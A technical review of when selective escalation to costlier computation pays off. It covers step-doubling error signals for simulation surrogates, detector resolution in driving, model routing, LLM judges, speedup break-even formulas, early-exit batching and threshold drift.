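In the real system, two steps of T/2 lead to the same state as one step of T, so any difference between the network's direct and two-pass predictions comes from its errors. Suppose the direct prediction puts a chemical front 6.4 mm from its source. The signal is 0.1 mm if the two-pass prediction puts the front at 6.3 mm, and 1.2 mm if it puts the front at 5.2 mm. In the second case, at least one of the predictions must be wrong by 0.6 mm or more, but that could be the two-pass prediction, which the system does not use as its answer.

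Lakshmanan and Chopra also derive an upper bound on the signal in regions where the physics is smooth. Assume that the network's error is at most ε for both spans, and that over a time T/2 the real system enlarges a difference between two states by at most a factor L. The direct prediction is then wrong by at most ε. The first half-step is also wrong by at most ε, which the real dynamics enlarge to at most Lε, and the second half-step adds an error of at most ε. Together,

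ê ≤ ε + Lε + ε = ε(2 + L).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 3, the signal cannot exceed 0.05. A value of 0.2 would mean the network's error exceeds 0.01 or the region is not smooth. At a shock wave, two almost identical states can develop very differently, so L has no limit and the bound does not apply.

A network can have a small signal and still have a large error. One that always returned its input unchanged would have a signal of zero but be wrong whenever anything moved. Lakshmanan and Chopra produced such networks by training only for agreement between the two predictions. The disagreement fell by about six orders of magnitude while the error stayed the same. The signal became useful only when they trained the network on the solver's results, which are labels.

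### Six signals on three physical systems

The researchers tested the signals on a chemical reaction with moving fronts, a compressible gas with shock waves, and a ball bouncing inside a box. The AUROC here measures how well a signal picks out the quarter of cases with the largest errors. The table shows results averaged over spans of 16, 32 and 64 steps.

| Signal | Chemical reaction | Gas flow | Bouncing ball | All nine tests |
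|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-doubling | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Error predictor trained on labelled errors | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Width of a calibrated prediction range | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Steepness of the field | 0.45 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Random changes to the input | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Step-doubling's lead may be partly luck. When the researchers trained each surrogate three times from different starting weights, the average for the same nine tests was about 0.77, the same as the ensemble's. The gas-flow average fell from 0.95 to 0.75, while the bouncing-ball average rose from 0.76 to 0.82. They did not repeat the tests this way for the other signals, so the safest conclusion is that step-doubling ranks errors about as well as an ensemble of three. It needs one trained network instead of three,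 although both methods take three passes per prediction.

The last signal in the table measures how much the network's outputs vary across slightly altered copies of the input. On gas flow, its AUROC was 0.12, 0.09 and 0.38 for the three spans, so cases with more variation tended to have smaller errors. Reversing the order would have given 0.88, 0.91 and 0.62, but a developer would need labelled cases to know to do this, and it would have made selection worse on the other two systems.

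Signals based on physical knowledge also had mixed results. For the ball, the change in total energy had an average AUROC of 0.80 over six spans, compared with 0.86 for step-doubling in the same test. The change in momentum was no better than chance, at 0.50, because every bounce reverses part of the momentum even when the prediction is right. For gas flow, Richardson extrapolation, which runs the solver at full and half step size and compares the results, was near or below chance for spans of four steps or more. It estimates where the solver's steps are too coarse, but the network made its errors elsewhere, mostly at shocks.

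Step-doubling failed when the researchers changed gravity and the ball's bounciness to values far outside the training data. The AUROC for 16 steps was 0.44, though it averaged 0.59 in the repeated training runs. The average for 32 steps in those runs was 0.43. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute the failure to the surrogates miscounting bounces. If the direct and two-pass predictions both miss the same bounce, they agree on a wrong position, just as ensemble members can share an error.

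### Sending a quarter of the simulations to the solver

In the default setting, the gate sends the quarter of simulations with the largest step-doubling signals to the solver. For spans of 64 steps, this reduced the average error by 43% to 52%, depending on the system. A random quarter would have reduced it by 25%, because the solver provides the reference answer and so has zero error by definition. The quarter that step-doubling selected therefore contained about half of the total error. The researchers did not compare this with an oracle, so it is unclear how much more error a perfect ranking would have removed.

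The gate reduced the error by more than 25% in all 54 combinations of system, time span and degree of shift. But 25% may be too low a baseline for shifted data. The threshold came from unshifted validation data, so if the shift generally raised the signal, the gate sent more than a quarter of the simulations to the solver. Choosing the same number at random would then also have removed more than 25% of the error. This could explain why the gate reduced the error by 36% in the bouncing-ball test, where the AUROC was 0.44. It may also be because AUROC ignores the size of the errors, so a signal can miss most of the bad cases and still find a few of the worst.

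### Better detection and worse braking

The gain from extra computation is easy to define when the solver is always right, but in driving, a more accurate view of the road can lead to a worse action. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Ho, 2026) studies systems in which a detector finds vehicles and people in each camera image at a resolution of 320 pixels. Escalating means running the same detector at 640 pixels. A controller or planner uses the detected objects to choose an action, and a loss function scores the action against the recorded positions of the real objects. The benefit of escalating is the loss with the 320-pixel detections minus the loss with the 640-pixel detections.

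The simplest controller only brakes. It considers objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide in front of the car and calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres behind the most urgent one. It then keeps its speed, slows at 2.5 m/s² or brakes at 6 m/s². If a is the chosen deceleration, a\* is the one that the real objects require, and a_prev is the previous one, the loss is

max(0, a\* − a)² + 0.12 · max(0, a − a\*)² + 0.02 · |a − a_prev|,

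plus 6 if the car brakes too little by 8 m/s² or more. Braking too little therefore adds about eight times as much to the loss as braking too much by the same amount.

In one frame, the low-resolution detector missed a bus that was outside the car's path, and the controller correctly kept its speed. The high-resolution detector found the bus, but the system misjudged its position and braked hard. The loss rose from 0 to 0.12 × 6² + 0.02 × 6 = 4.44.

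Across four driving datasets and several controllers and planners, 34% to 62% of the escalations that changed the loss made it worse. On all 850 scenes of one dataset, nuScenes, escalation changed the braking loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 47% of those. Using high resolution on every frame reduced the total loss by 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.3% to +17.4%. An oracle that could escalate at most a fifth of the frames reduced it by 31.4%. It escalated only the 4.5% of frames where doing so helped.

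The harm often came from detections of objects that did not exist. In one nuScenes test, the high-resolution detector added a false object that the controller reacted to in 76% of the harmed frames and 29% of the helped ones. When Pham Cong and Ho swapped detectors that found nearly the same share of real objects, 45.5% of the changes in loss were for the worse in one swap and 52.4% in another. The 47% on the 850 scenes is close to what a change to an equally good detector would produce, although higher resolution finds more real objects.

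### Ten signals in ten driving settings

Pham Cong and Ho tested ten signals that a system can compute before it escalates:

- the car's speed;
- the uncertainty of the low-resolution detections;
- their criticality, a measure of how urgent the detected objects appear;
- two predictors, one linear and one using decision trees, that estimate the benefit from 65 features such as the number, confidence and distance of the detections;
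- four predictors that read the list of the 25 most confident detections;
- a small network that looks at the image itself.

The seven predictors learned from frames with a known benefit. The ten settings combine nuScenes and a second dataset, KITTI, with different ways of choosing and scoring actions. Each setting has one version in which the system estimates object positions from the image and another in which correctly detected objects receive their true positions.

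The researchers let each signal escalate a fifth of the test frames, then separately added up the reductions in loss (benefit) and the increases (harm). Of 100 combinations of signal and setting, 11 had significantly more benefit than random choice and 9 had significantly less. For harm, 11 had significantly less and 12 had significantly more. With 95% intervals, two or three of 100 independent comparisons would fall on each side by chance. These comparisons are not independent because they share many frames, so the counts are only a rough guide.

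The next table gives averages over the ten settings, as a percentage of the total loss without escalation.

| Selector | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Network that looks at the image | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Other six predictors | 6.0–7.5 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Car's speed | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Oracle | 18.9 | 0 |

Most of the predictors' advantage came from finding more helpful escalations. They were not reliably better than random choice at avoiding harmful ones. The car's speed had the best average after the oracle, but its results varied greatly between settings. The table below shows the net gain of four signals as a percentage of the oracle's gain, where a negative value means escalation increased the loss. The list predictor is one of the four predictors that read the detections.

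| Setting | Random | Speed | Uncertainty | Decision trees | List predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, braking | 13 | 15 | 9 | 48 | 37 |
| nuScenes, learned planner | 9 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| KITTI, braking | 8 | 42 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| KITTI, braking and steering | −9 | −69 | 15 | 18 | 11 |
| The same, with true positions | 20 | 80 | 3 | 54 | 36 |

Speed worked for braking on KITTI because the deceleration needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, so there is more loss to remove at high speed. It was not significantly better than random choice in any nuScenes setting. Detection uncertainty was not significantly better than random choice in any of the ten settings. One likely reason is that the detector gives uncertainty only for objects it has found, while much of the benefit comes from objects it has missed.

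More data made the results for braking clearer. Pham Cong and Ho fitted the decision-tree predictor on 754 nuScenes scenes and tested it on 73 scenes from other recording sessions. It reduced the loss by 7.0 percentage points more than random choice did (interval 4.0 to 9.9). But predictors fitted on scenes from one city, Boston or Singapore, did not beat random choice in the other.

The predictor's training target also mattered. On another 228 scenes, the decision-tree predictor trained on the benefit to braking reduced the loss by 12.7%, compared with 27.9% for the oracle. When the researchers trained it on improvements in detection instead, the result ranged from a 3.3% increase in loss to a 0.8% reduction, depending on the measure of improvement. The 12.7% reduction is uncertain because a single scene contributed 59% of it. Telling the predictor which objects were really in the car's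 path, which no deployed system would know, raised the reduction to only 19.5%, so this missing information explains only part of the gap to the oracle.

All of these figures measure one decision at a time, with the rest of the drive unchanged. In simulations where the car kept driving for eight seconds after a single escalation, the safety loss changed in 70 cases. The change went in the same direction as the one-step benefit in 57% of them (interval 40% to 73%). The study therefore does not show that choosing frames by their one-step benefit makes driving safer.

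### Two definitions of benefit

The benefit of escalating can be defined in more than one way, even when both models only have to answer a question. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* compares two definitions. Its models read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The small model has 118 million parameters. The larger one has 278 million and needs about eight times as much arithmetic. The tests cover 15 African languages with 600 examples each. They exclude English, French and Swahili because the models had trained on examples from the same benchmark in those languages.

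The benefit of using the larger model can be defined as the change in the probability assigned to the correct label, or as the change in correctness, which is 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the small one is, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probability of the correct label rises from 0.05 to 0.30 while a wrong label has 0.50. The benefit is 0.25 by the first definition but 0 by the second, because the answer is still wrong. If the probability instead rises from 0.34 to 0.40 and overtakes the other labels, the answer changes from wrong to right, so the benefit is only 0.06 by the first definition but 1 by the second.

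The correlation between the two measures was 0.655, and different signals predicted each one. Two of the signals in the table describe the vectors a network computes for an input's tokens. Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors spread over, and angular dispersion measures how much their directions differ. The figures are rank correlations within each language, averaged over the languages.

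| Signal | Change in probability | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | −0.127 | −0.027 |
| Angular dispersion | 0.029 | −0.066 |
| Small model's confidence | 0.003 | −0.099 |

Effective rank predicted the change in probability but had no significant relation to the change in correctness, while confidence showed the opposite pattern. All the correlations are weak, and the strongest corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in rank. The effective rank values came from the same kind of network as the larger model in the routing test, so computing them would take about as much work as running the larger model.

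Pooling the languages made some signals look much better. The correlation between angular dispersion in a middle layer and the change in probability was 0.296 over all examples but 0.061 within languages. About three quarters of the variation in this signal was between languages, so it mostly indicated the language of the text. A gate could still use that information if escalation helps more in some languages, but the name of the language would be a simpler signal.

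The routing test covered the 11 languages in which the small model did better than chance. The router was trained on ten languages and tested on the eleventh, with each language held out in turn. The small model alone was right on 42.6% of examples and the larger one on 57.7%. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Combined" is a router trained to predict the change in correctness using confidence and the vector measurements.

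| Examples escalated | Random | Confidence | Combined | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.7 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 61.3 |
| 40% | 48.6 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 68.8 |
| 60% | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 68.8 |
| 80% | 54.8 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 68.8 |

The combined router beat random choice by at most 2.6 points, about 15% of the oracle's margin at the same budget. The oracle was 11 points more accurate than the larger model alone. The study reports that this took 60% of the compute, but that figure leaves out running the small model on every example, which adds about another eighth. However, the oracle had already reached the same accuracy when it escalated 40% of examples.

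The study concludes that routing was not worthwhile, because no practical router was as accurate as the larger model alone. This is a strict test, since most routing systems accept slightly lower accuracy to save computation. When 60% of examples were escalated, choosing them by confidence gave 77% of the improvement from using the larger model on everything, compared with 62% for choosing them at random.

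Luck probably explains some of the gap between the routers and the oracle, which weakens the study's use of the oracle's result as evidence that a router could learn to do much better. If two models guessed independently at random among three labels, each would be right a third of the time, but an oracle that chose the right answer whenever either model had it would be right 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the time. No signal could predict which guess to use. The small model in this study was only nine points above chance, so some of its correct answers were probably lucky.

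### Judge scores that tie

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, giving each answer a score from 0 to 100. The system kept the answer with the highest score. For escalated prompts, it used reference scores instead, so it always chose the best answer by the study's measure. The extra computation is therefore right by definition, as it was for the physical simulations. The gate escalated the prompts with the smallest margin between the judge's two highest scores. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

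| Prompts escalated | Random | Smallest margin | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.814 |
| 25% | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.834 |
| 50% | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

The margin was almost useless because the judge used only about 20 different scores. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, so the margin was zero.

The study offers a second explanation, based on writing the expected gain as

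P(the judge is wrong) × the average loss when it is wrong.

A 40% chance of losing 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.4 both give an expected gain of 0.04. Prompts with a larger margin had slightly fewer errors, but those errors tended to do more harm, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This cancellation could matter for a judge with finer scores, but here the ties are probably the main cause.

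On a sample of 500 prompts, two other signals each had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain, compared with 0.01 for the margin. One was the width of the range that the judge gave for each score when asked for a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The other was the spread of five separate scores for the same answer. When a quarter of the prompts were escalated, average quality was 0.798 for random choice, 0.800 for the margin, 0.808 for the width of the range and 0.836 for the oracle. The width of the range therefore achieved 26% of the oracle's improvement over random choice, and the margin achieved 5%.

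The ranges contained the reference score only 74% of the time, so they were too narrow, but their widths still helped rank the prompts. Wider ranges came with more frequent errors and larger losses, so these two parts of the expected gain did not cancel out. The signal was weaker on a set of mathematics problems with known answers, where its correlation with the gain was 0.13.

### Why the physical simulations were easier

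When the second step is an exact solver, the optimal escalation rule only requires a signal to rank the first step's errors. In the studies where the second step could also be wrong, signals had to predict its mistakes as well. The larger language model turned 11.2% of the small model's answers from right to wrong, and the high-resolution detector often made the controller's action worse.

The driving study includes a test of this explanation. In the KITTI setting with braking and steering, escalation harmed 48% of the frames it affected when the system estimated the objects' positions, but only 3% when correctly detected objects received their true positions. This change raised the decision-tree predictor's share of the oracle's gain from 18% to 54%. It raised the share for speed from −69% to 80%, although speed was still not significantly better than random choice at this budget. The share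 for detection uncertainty fell from 15% to 3%, significantly worse than random choice. A reliable second step made some signals more useful, but it did not help a signal that selected the wrong frames. The judge's margin also failed, even though the reference scores were always right.

The surrogates' errors were also concentrated at fronts, shocks and collisions, where a small difference in the state can have large effects. One long step and two short ones tend to disagree in the same places. This disagreement failed as a signal when the errors had a different cause, as with the miscounted bounces. In driving, the benefit of extra computation often depended on an object missing from the low-resolution output, so the signals could detect it only through indirect clues such as speed or the surrounding traffic.

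Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Lakshmanan and Chopra measured the error in a predicted state, which can fall by any amount, so a roughly correct ranking still removes much of it. In the driving and language studies, extra computation often didn't change the measured outcome. Better detections had no effect on the braking loss unless they changed the command, and both models were right or both were wrong on 64% of the language examples. If an engineer used the gas simulation only to check whether the pressure exceeded a safety limit, many of the errors that step-doubling finds would not affect the answer, and the same signal could look much less useful, even with an exact solver.

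## When does selection save computation after its own cost is counted?

A gate that sends a quarter of the simulations to an exact solver, as in Lakshmanan and Chopra's tests, cuts total running time by less than three quarters, because the surrogate and the signal take time and the rest of the program still has to run. If the surrogate and the signal take more time than the avoided solver calls would have taken, the gate makes the program slower.

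### The speedup formula

*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) measured these costs in a simulation of a collapsing star. The simulation divides the star into cells. At every time step, a solver takes 0.34 milliseconds per cell to calculate how neutrinos exchange energy and momentum with matter. The researchers trained a network to predict the solver's result. Their gate computed the Mahalanobis distance between each cell's state and the training data, then sent distant cells to the solver and the rest to the network.

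Four quantities determine the speedup:

- f is the solver's share of the running time in the original program.
- d is the fraction of cells that the gate escalates to the solver.
- r is the network's time per cell divided by the solver's.
- g is the gate's time per cell divided by the solver's.

Every cell takes g. Escalated cells also take a full solver call, and the others take r. The part of the program that used to be the solver therefore takes g + d + (1 − d)r times as long as before, while the remaining share, 1 − f, does not change. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

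S = 1 / (1 − f[1 − (g + d + (1 − d)r)]).

The gate breaks even when g + d + (1 − d)r = 1, which gives

d = (1 − g − r)/(1 − r).

The second formula does not include the share f, because f affects how much time the gate can save or waste but not which of the two happens. If g is larger than 1 − r, the gate loses time even when it escalates nothing.

In the early part of the collapse, f was 0.119, g was 0.391, r was 0.17 and d was 0.968. The replaced part took 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17 ≈ 1.36 times as long as the solver alone, so

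S = 1/(1 + 0.119 × 0.36) ≈ 0.96.

The simulation was about 4% slower with the gate than without it. The gate escalated 97% of the cells, and it would have saved time only if it had escalated fewer than 53%.

The researchers also measured the gate's running time with faster compiler settings and with a simplified distance that ignores correlations between features. The last column below gives the formula's result for each version, assuming that each escalates the same 96.8% of cells.

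| Gate | g | Break-even share | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distance, as deployed | 0.391 | 53% | 0.96 |
| Full distance, faster compiler settings | 0.153 | 82% | 0.985 |
| Simplified distance | 0.016 | 98% | 1.001 |
| Free gate | 0 | 100% | 1.003 |

Even a free gate would save only 0.3%, because the solver still does almost all of its original work.

### The limit set by the rest of the program

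A perfect network that took no time and needed no gate would give a speedup of 1/(1 − f), where f is the solver's share of the run time. The star simulation runs as several parallel processes, and the slowest one determines how long each time step takes. On that process, the solver took 12% to 18% of the time, depending on the phase of the collapse, so the limit on the speedup was between 1.14 and 1.21. Thümmler and Kuroda had first expected a limit of about 2.7, because the solver took the most time per call of any physics routine and they had treated that per-call time as a share of the total run time.

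They also ran a network without a gate. It was 5.8 times faster per cell than the solver, but a time step took 0.296 seconds instead of 0.318, a difference so small that they call it a tie. With f = 0.169 for this phase, the formula predicts a speedup of 1.16. One reason the measured speedup was smaller is that taking work away from the slowest process makes another process the slowest, so the formula can overestimate the speedup of parallel programs.

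A surrogate can save more time when the step it replaces takes up most of the running time. Thümmler and Kuroda cite another star simulation, by Fan and colleagues (2022), in which nuclear reactions took 59.5% of the running time before a surrogate network reduced that share to 29.4%. Fan and colleagues did not report the total time, but if the rest of the program was unchanged, these shares imply a speedup of about 1.7 times.

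### A simulation that leaves its training data

The gate escalated nearly every cell because the network's outputs become its inputs at the next time step. A small error moves the state slightly away from the training data. The network is less accurate there, so the next error moves the state further. When the network ran alone, its states were 73 times as far from the recorded solver states as the solver states were from one another. Entropy reached 62, but it never exceeded 7.8 in the real data. A gate that correctly detects unfamiliar states has to send nearly all of these cells to the solver.

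The gate escalated nearly all cells even with better networks. It escalated 99.7% with a network that kept the simulation running for a median of 82 steps, and 98.1% with one that kept it running for a median of 326. Replacing the distance with ensemble disagreement raised the AUROC for detecting drifted states from 0.91 to 0.96, but the gate still escalated 94% of cells.

An ensemble also takes more computation than a single network. Under Kolawole and colleagues' formula for cascades, two networks with r = 0.17, run one after the other, would break even at 66% escalation, and five would break even at 15%. Six would take longer than the solver even if the gate escalated nothing.

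Drift may not fully explain the high escalation rate. The 73-fold distance comes from runs without the solver. In the gated runs, the solver handled nearly every cell, which should have kept the state much closer to a real trajectory, yet the gate still flagged almost everything. A strict threshold or ordinary differences between simulations could contribute. Counting the cells the gate flags in a solver-only run would separate these causes.

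Accuracy on held-out data did not help identify networks that would stay stable. One network explained 98% of the variance in held-out data but crashed the simulation within two steps. Across 14 networks, prediction error had almost no rank correlation with the number of steps survived (−0.04) once the researchers accounted for whether each network had trained on a narrow or a broad range of cells.

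To correct for drift, the researchers recorded the states that the network reached, had the solver label them, and retrained the network on them. In the early collapse, this extended the best run from 102 to 557 steps. After the core had rebounded, it shortened the average run from 64 steps to 6. Adding a penalty on how strongly the network responds to its own earlier outputs gave a median run of 1,086 steps in the early phase, which lasts 53,203 steps.

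In *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout*, Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to call the solver on about 30% of the time steps in a fluid simulation, with a penalty for calling it more or less often. Total error over 20 steps was 0.312 for a network alone, 0.186 with solver calls at random times, and 0.164 when the policy chose the times for the same number of calls. Most of the improvement therefore came from calling the solver at all. Timing mattered more when conditions at the edge of the fluid changed partway through. The policy then beat random timing in 80.5% of simulations, compared with 57% under constant conditions.

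### Errors below the gate's notice

A gated simulation can finish without crashing and still be wrong. Thümmler and Kuroda's gate detected large errors with an AUROC of 0.996, but the AUROC fell to 0.66 when they also counted much smaller errors, which were the ones that accumulated.

A gated run and a solver-only run were started from the same state. The solver handled 99.88% of the cells in the gated run. For about 600 steps, the density at the star's center differed between the runs by less than 0.2%. The gated run's density then fell behind steadily, by about 0.0037 percentage points per step, and after 6,000 steps it was 19.9% below the solver-only run's. The gated run never crashed, so it would have passed a test that only counted completed steps.

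In this simulation, the total error grew steadily to almost 20 points over 5,400 steps, which suggests that the errors at each step mostly had the same sign. If errors of 0.0037 points had random signs, they would largely cancel, and the typical total would be 0.0037 × √5,400 ≈ 0.27 points.

### Choosing which predictions to explain

Selection is much more likely to save computation when the signal takes far less computation than the work it controls and one decision does not affect the next input. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) studied such a case in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They used LIME, which explains a prediction by running the model on many altered versions of the input and estimating how much each feature influences the output. Each explanation used 5,000 versions, while the signal, the variance of 50 Monte Carlo dropout passes,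 took 1% as many model runs.

If the signal takes m runs, an explanation takes n, and the system leaves a share ν of the inputs unexplained, the cost relative to explaining everything is

q = m/n + (1 − ν).

Skipping half of the inputs gives q = 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. This is the earlier formula with f = 1 and r = 0, because explanation is the only work counted and nothing replaces it for skipped inputs. With g = 0.01, the gate saves model runs as long as it sends fewer than 99% of the inputs to be explained.

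The system reverses the usual direction of selection by explaining the inputs with low uncertainty and skipping the others, because explanations of uncertain predictions tend to change when the input changes slightly. Stability here is Kendall's τ between the rankings of features before and after adding noise, and it equals 1 if the order stays the same. Skipping half of the inputs raised LIME's average stability from 0.635 to 0.692 on a bean dataset and from 0.751 to 0.811 on a rice dataset, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 on a wine dataset.

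Explaining a random half of the inputs would take 0.50 of the full computation, slightly less than using the gate. The saving therefore comes from skipping inputs, and the signal justifies its 1% of the computation only if the remaining explanations are better, which they were not on the wine data. Mikriukov and colleagues also propose giving uncertain predictions a more thorough explanation instead of none. They did not test this version, which would save less.

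### Fewer operations in the same time

Both formulas need costs measured in time, and operation counts can be a poor substitute. Ibrahim, Burger and Jonathan (2026) tested this with Fourier neural operators in *Conformally Calibrated Adaptive Computation in Neural Operators*. Each layer converts a field into waves of different frequencies, called modes, multiplies the lowest-frequency modes by learned weights, and converts the result back. Their networks predicted, among other things, how a fluid flows through ground of varying permeability.

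Simple inputs might need fewer modes. Reducing the modes from 12 to 2 along each of two dimensions cuts the multiplications applied to them by a factor of 36. But on a graphics processor, the time for a batch of 20 inputs fell only from 11.11 to 11.03 milliseconds, or 0.7%. Most of the time goes to the conversions to and from modes and to the step that mixes the network's channels (the parallel values it stores at each grid point), and these still cover the full grid.

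A batch took about 0.4 times as long with 8 channels as with 32, but it was difficult to choose how many channels to use for each input. Disagreement between the narrow and full networks tracked the error well, but measuring it requires running the full network on every input.

The researchers therefore used the roughness of the input, measured as the average change between neighboring grid points. Smooth inputs went to 8 channels and rough ones to 32. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on labelled examples, so that the error would exceed a chosen tolerance at most 10% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, if new inputs come from the same distribution. The system took 0.52 to 0.95 times as long as the full network, including the selector's time. Computing the roughness took about a tenth of the full network's time.

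A fixed number of channels, calibrated in the same way, was usually better. The table shows one of three training runs, with batches of 64. Times are relative to the full network.

| Error tolerance | Selector: time | Selector: within tolerance | Fixed channels | Fixed: time | Fixed: within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.88 | 89.6% | 24 | 0.79 | 92.4% |
| 0.024 | 0.71 | 87.3% | 16 | 0.59 | 95.6% |
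| 0.028 | 0.54 | 90.5% | 16 | 0.59 | 97.3% |

Over the three runs, calibration succeeded in eight of nine settings. The fixed network was faster in six of those eight and met the tolerance more often in all eight. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the selector, which could choose only 8 or 32 channels, while the fixed network could also have 16 or 24. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained a separate network for each width, neither approach was consistently faster.

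Another test used inputs with a far wider range of permeability than the training data. In the reported run, the selector sent every input to the full network, and none of the predictions was within tolerance. The system then takes longer than the full network alone, with no benefit.

### Batches and waiting

Graphics processors are efficient when they apply the same operations to many inputs at once, but selection gives some inputs more computation than others. At each step of generating text, the processor reads a large language model's weights from memory once for the whole batch of requests. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.4 milliseconds per step for 16 requests to Llama-2-70B and 28.1 milliseconds for 47, so nearly three times as many requests took about a tenth longer.

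In an early-exit model, a token skips the deeper layers if the prediction at an intermediate layer is confident enough. Suppose 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers. The average token then uses 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325 of the layers, which makes a single request about 3.1 times as fast. In a batch of 16 with independent exits, all the tokens exit early in only 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of steps, and in a batch of 47, they do so in fewer than 1%. In the remaining steps, the processor still has to read the deeper layers' weights. Letting each token skip these layers separately raised the 70-billion-parameter model's throughput by at most 7%.

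DREX recovers more of the gain by holding unfinished tokens until it can run those from several steps through the deep layers together. It can also continue a waiting request from a provisional guess and check the guess later. With simulated exits at the 90% rate and 40% of guesses correct, throughput was about 2.2 times that of the ordinary model. But the longest pauses between a request's tokens became about 2.6 times as long as usual, and limiting them reduced the speedup to about 1.5 times. Existing early-exit models can't exit this often without a large loss of quality.

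A gate between two models has the same problem. If it sends one request in twenty to the larger model, that model either runs nearly empty batches or delays requests until there are enough to fill a batch.

Looped language models make batching easier because they pass each token through the same block of layers a variable number of times. A token on its second pass and one on its fourth need the same weights, so they can share a batch. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, built a scheduler that adds a new token to the batch whenever one exits. With Ouro, a model that has almost no layers outside the loop, throughput was 1.32 to 1.53 times that of running every token to full depth, which was 96% to 99% of the estimated maximum. They replayed recorded exit decisions, so these figures measure the scheduling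 and not the quality of the decisions.

Their estimate of the maximum allows for the time the model spends reading the prompt, which early exits do not shorten. If reading takes a share α of the time and generation becomes S_gen times as fast, the total speedup is

1/(α + (1 − α)/S_gen).

In their tests, α ranged from 3.7% to 36%. A generation speedup of 1.5 gives a total speedup of 1.47 when α is 3.7% and 1.27 when α is 36%.

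### What a report of savings should include

The main figure reported should be the measured time of the complete system on named hardware, including the signal, data transfer and input sorting. Timing the parts separately can mislead. Thümmler and Kuroda first measured their gate in a small test program, where g was 0.031, less than a tenth of its value in the simulation. At that value, the break-even share would have been 96%, and the gate would have looked nearly worthwhile. The network's measured time depends just as much on its implementation. One of their networks took 2.3 milliseconds per cell in its first version, 0.27 with an optimized matrix library, and 0.094 when the library also processed cells in batches. The solver took 0.34 milliseconds, so the same network could appear about seven times slower than the solver or more than three times faster.

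The report should give the batch size and both throughput and delay, since a system can improve one while worsening the other. It should also give the share of inputs escalated and the quality of the final results. For a simulation, quality means agreement with a solver-only run over the full length of the simulation, because completing the run is too weak a test.

The savings also depend on the baseline. Thümmler and Kuroda cite a survey by McGreivy and Hakim (2024), who found that 79% of articles claiming to beat a standard numerical method for fluid equations had used a weak baseline. For a gate, the useful baselines are the more compute-intensive method on every input, the less compute-intensive one on every input, random escalation at the same rate, and the best fixed model of intermediate size. The last two show whether choosing inputs individually was worthwhile.

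Srikishan and colleagues include random timing but leave the solver-only run out of their time comparison, so it is unclear how much time their policy saves. They also rank methods by error divided by running time, with lower values counted as better, so a slower method scores better than a faster one with the same error. For example, an error of 0.2 scores 0.2 after one second and 0.02 after ten.

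## How can a signal be trusted when no labels arrive after deployment?

Before deployment, a developer can test a gate on inputs with known answers. After deployment, the inputs may change, and without labels the developer sees only the signal, the model's answers and the number of escalations. None of these directly shows how many of the answers the system keeps are wrong. The developer has to assume something about how the new inputs relate to the old ones, or collect a few new labels.

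### Ranking, threshold and escalated fraction

A gate can fail in three ways. Its ranking fails if wrong answers no longer tend to get higher signal values than right ones. Its threshold fails if the signal's values shift and the old cut-off selects a different share of the inputs. Its escalated fraction fails if it becomes too large or too small for the number of errors. Without labels, the developer can observe only the escalated fraction.

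Suppose an uncertainty signal follows a bell curve on validation data, and the developer sets the threshold so that the gate escalates 20% of inputs. A new camera then shifts all the signal's values by the same amount.

| Movement of the signal, in standard deviations | Share escalated at the old threshold |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3% |
| −0.5 | 9% |
| 0 | 20% |
| +0.5 | 37% |
| +1 | 56% |

The inputs are in the same order in every row, so the AUROC is also the same. This movement is called threshold drift. A change in the escalated share doesn't prove that something is wrong, because harder inputs should cause more escalations.

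The developer could instead fix the escalated share at 20% by escalating the most uncertain fifth of recent inputs. This controls the computation but hides a rise in errors. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the 200 escalated inputs include 70 of those errors. The system then keeps 30 wrong answers among 800, or 3.8%. If a shift raises the errors to 300, the escalated share stays at 20%, but even a perfect ranking leaves 100 wrong answers among the 800 kept, or 12.5%.

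*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) measured threshold drift in a cascade of two image classifiers. The gate escalated an image to the larger network when the small network's confidence was below 0.7. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it escalated 50.5% and the cascade was 92.2% accurate. On sequences of gradually degraded images, it escalated only 34% to 39%, and accuracy fell to 80% to 85%. The cascade's answers also changed less from one frame to the next, so a developer monitoring computation and stability would have seen both appear to improve.

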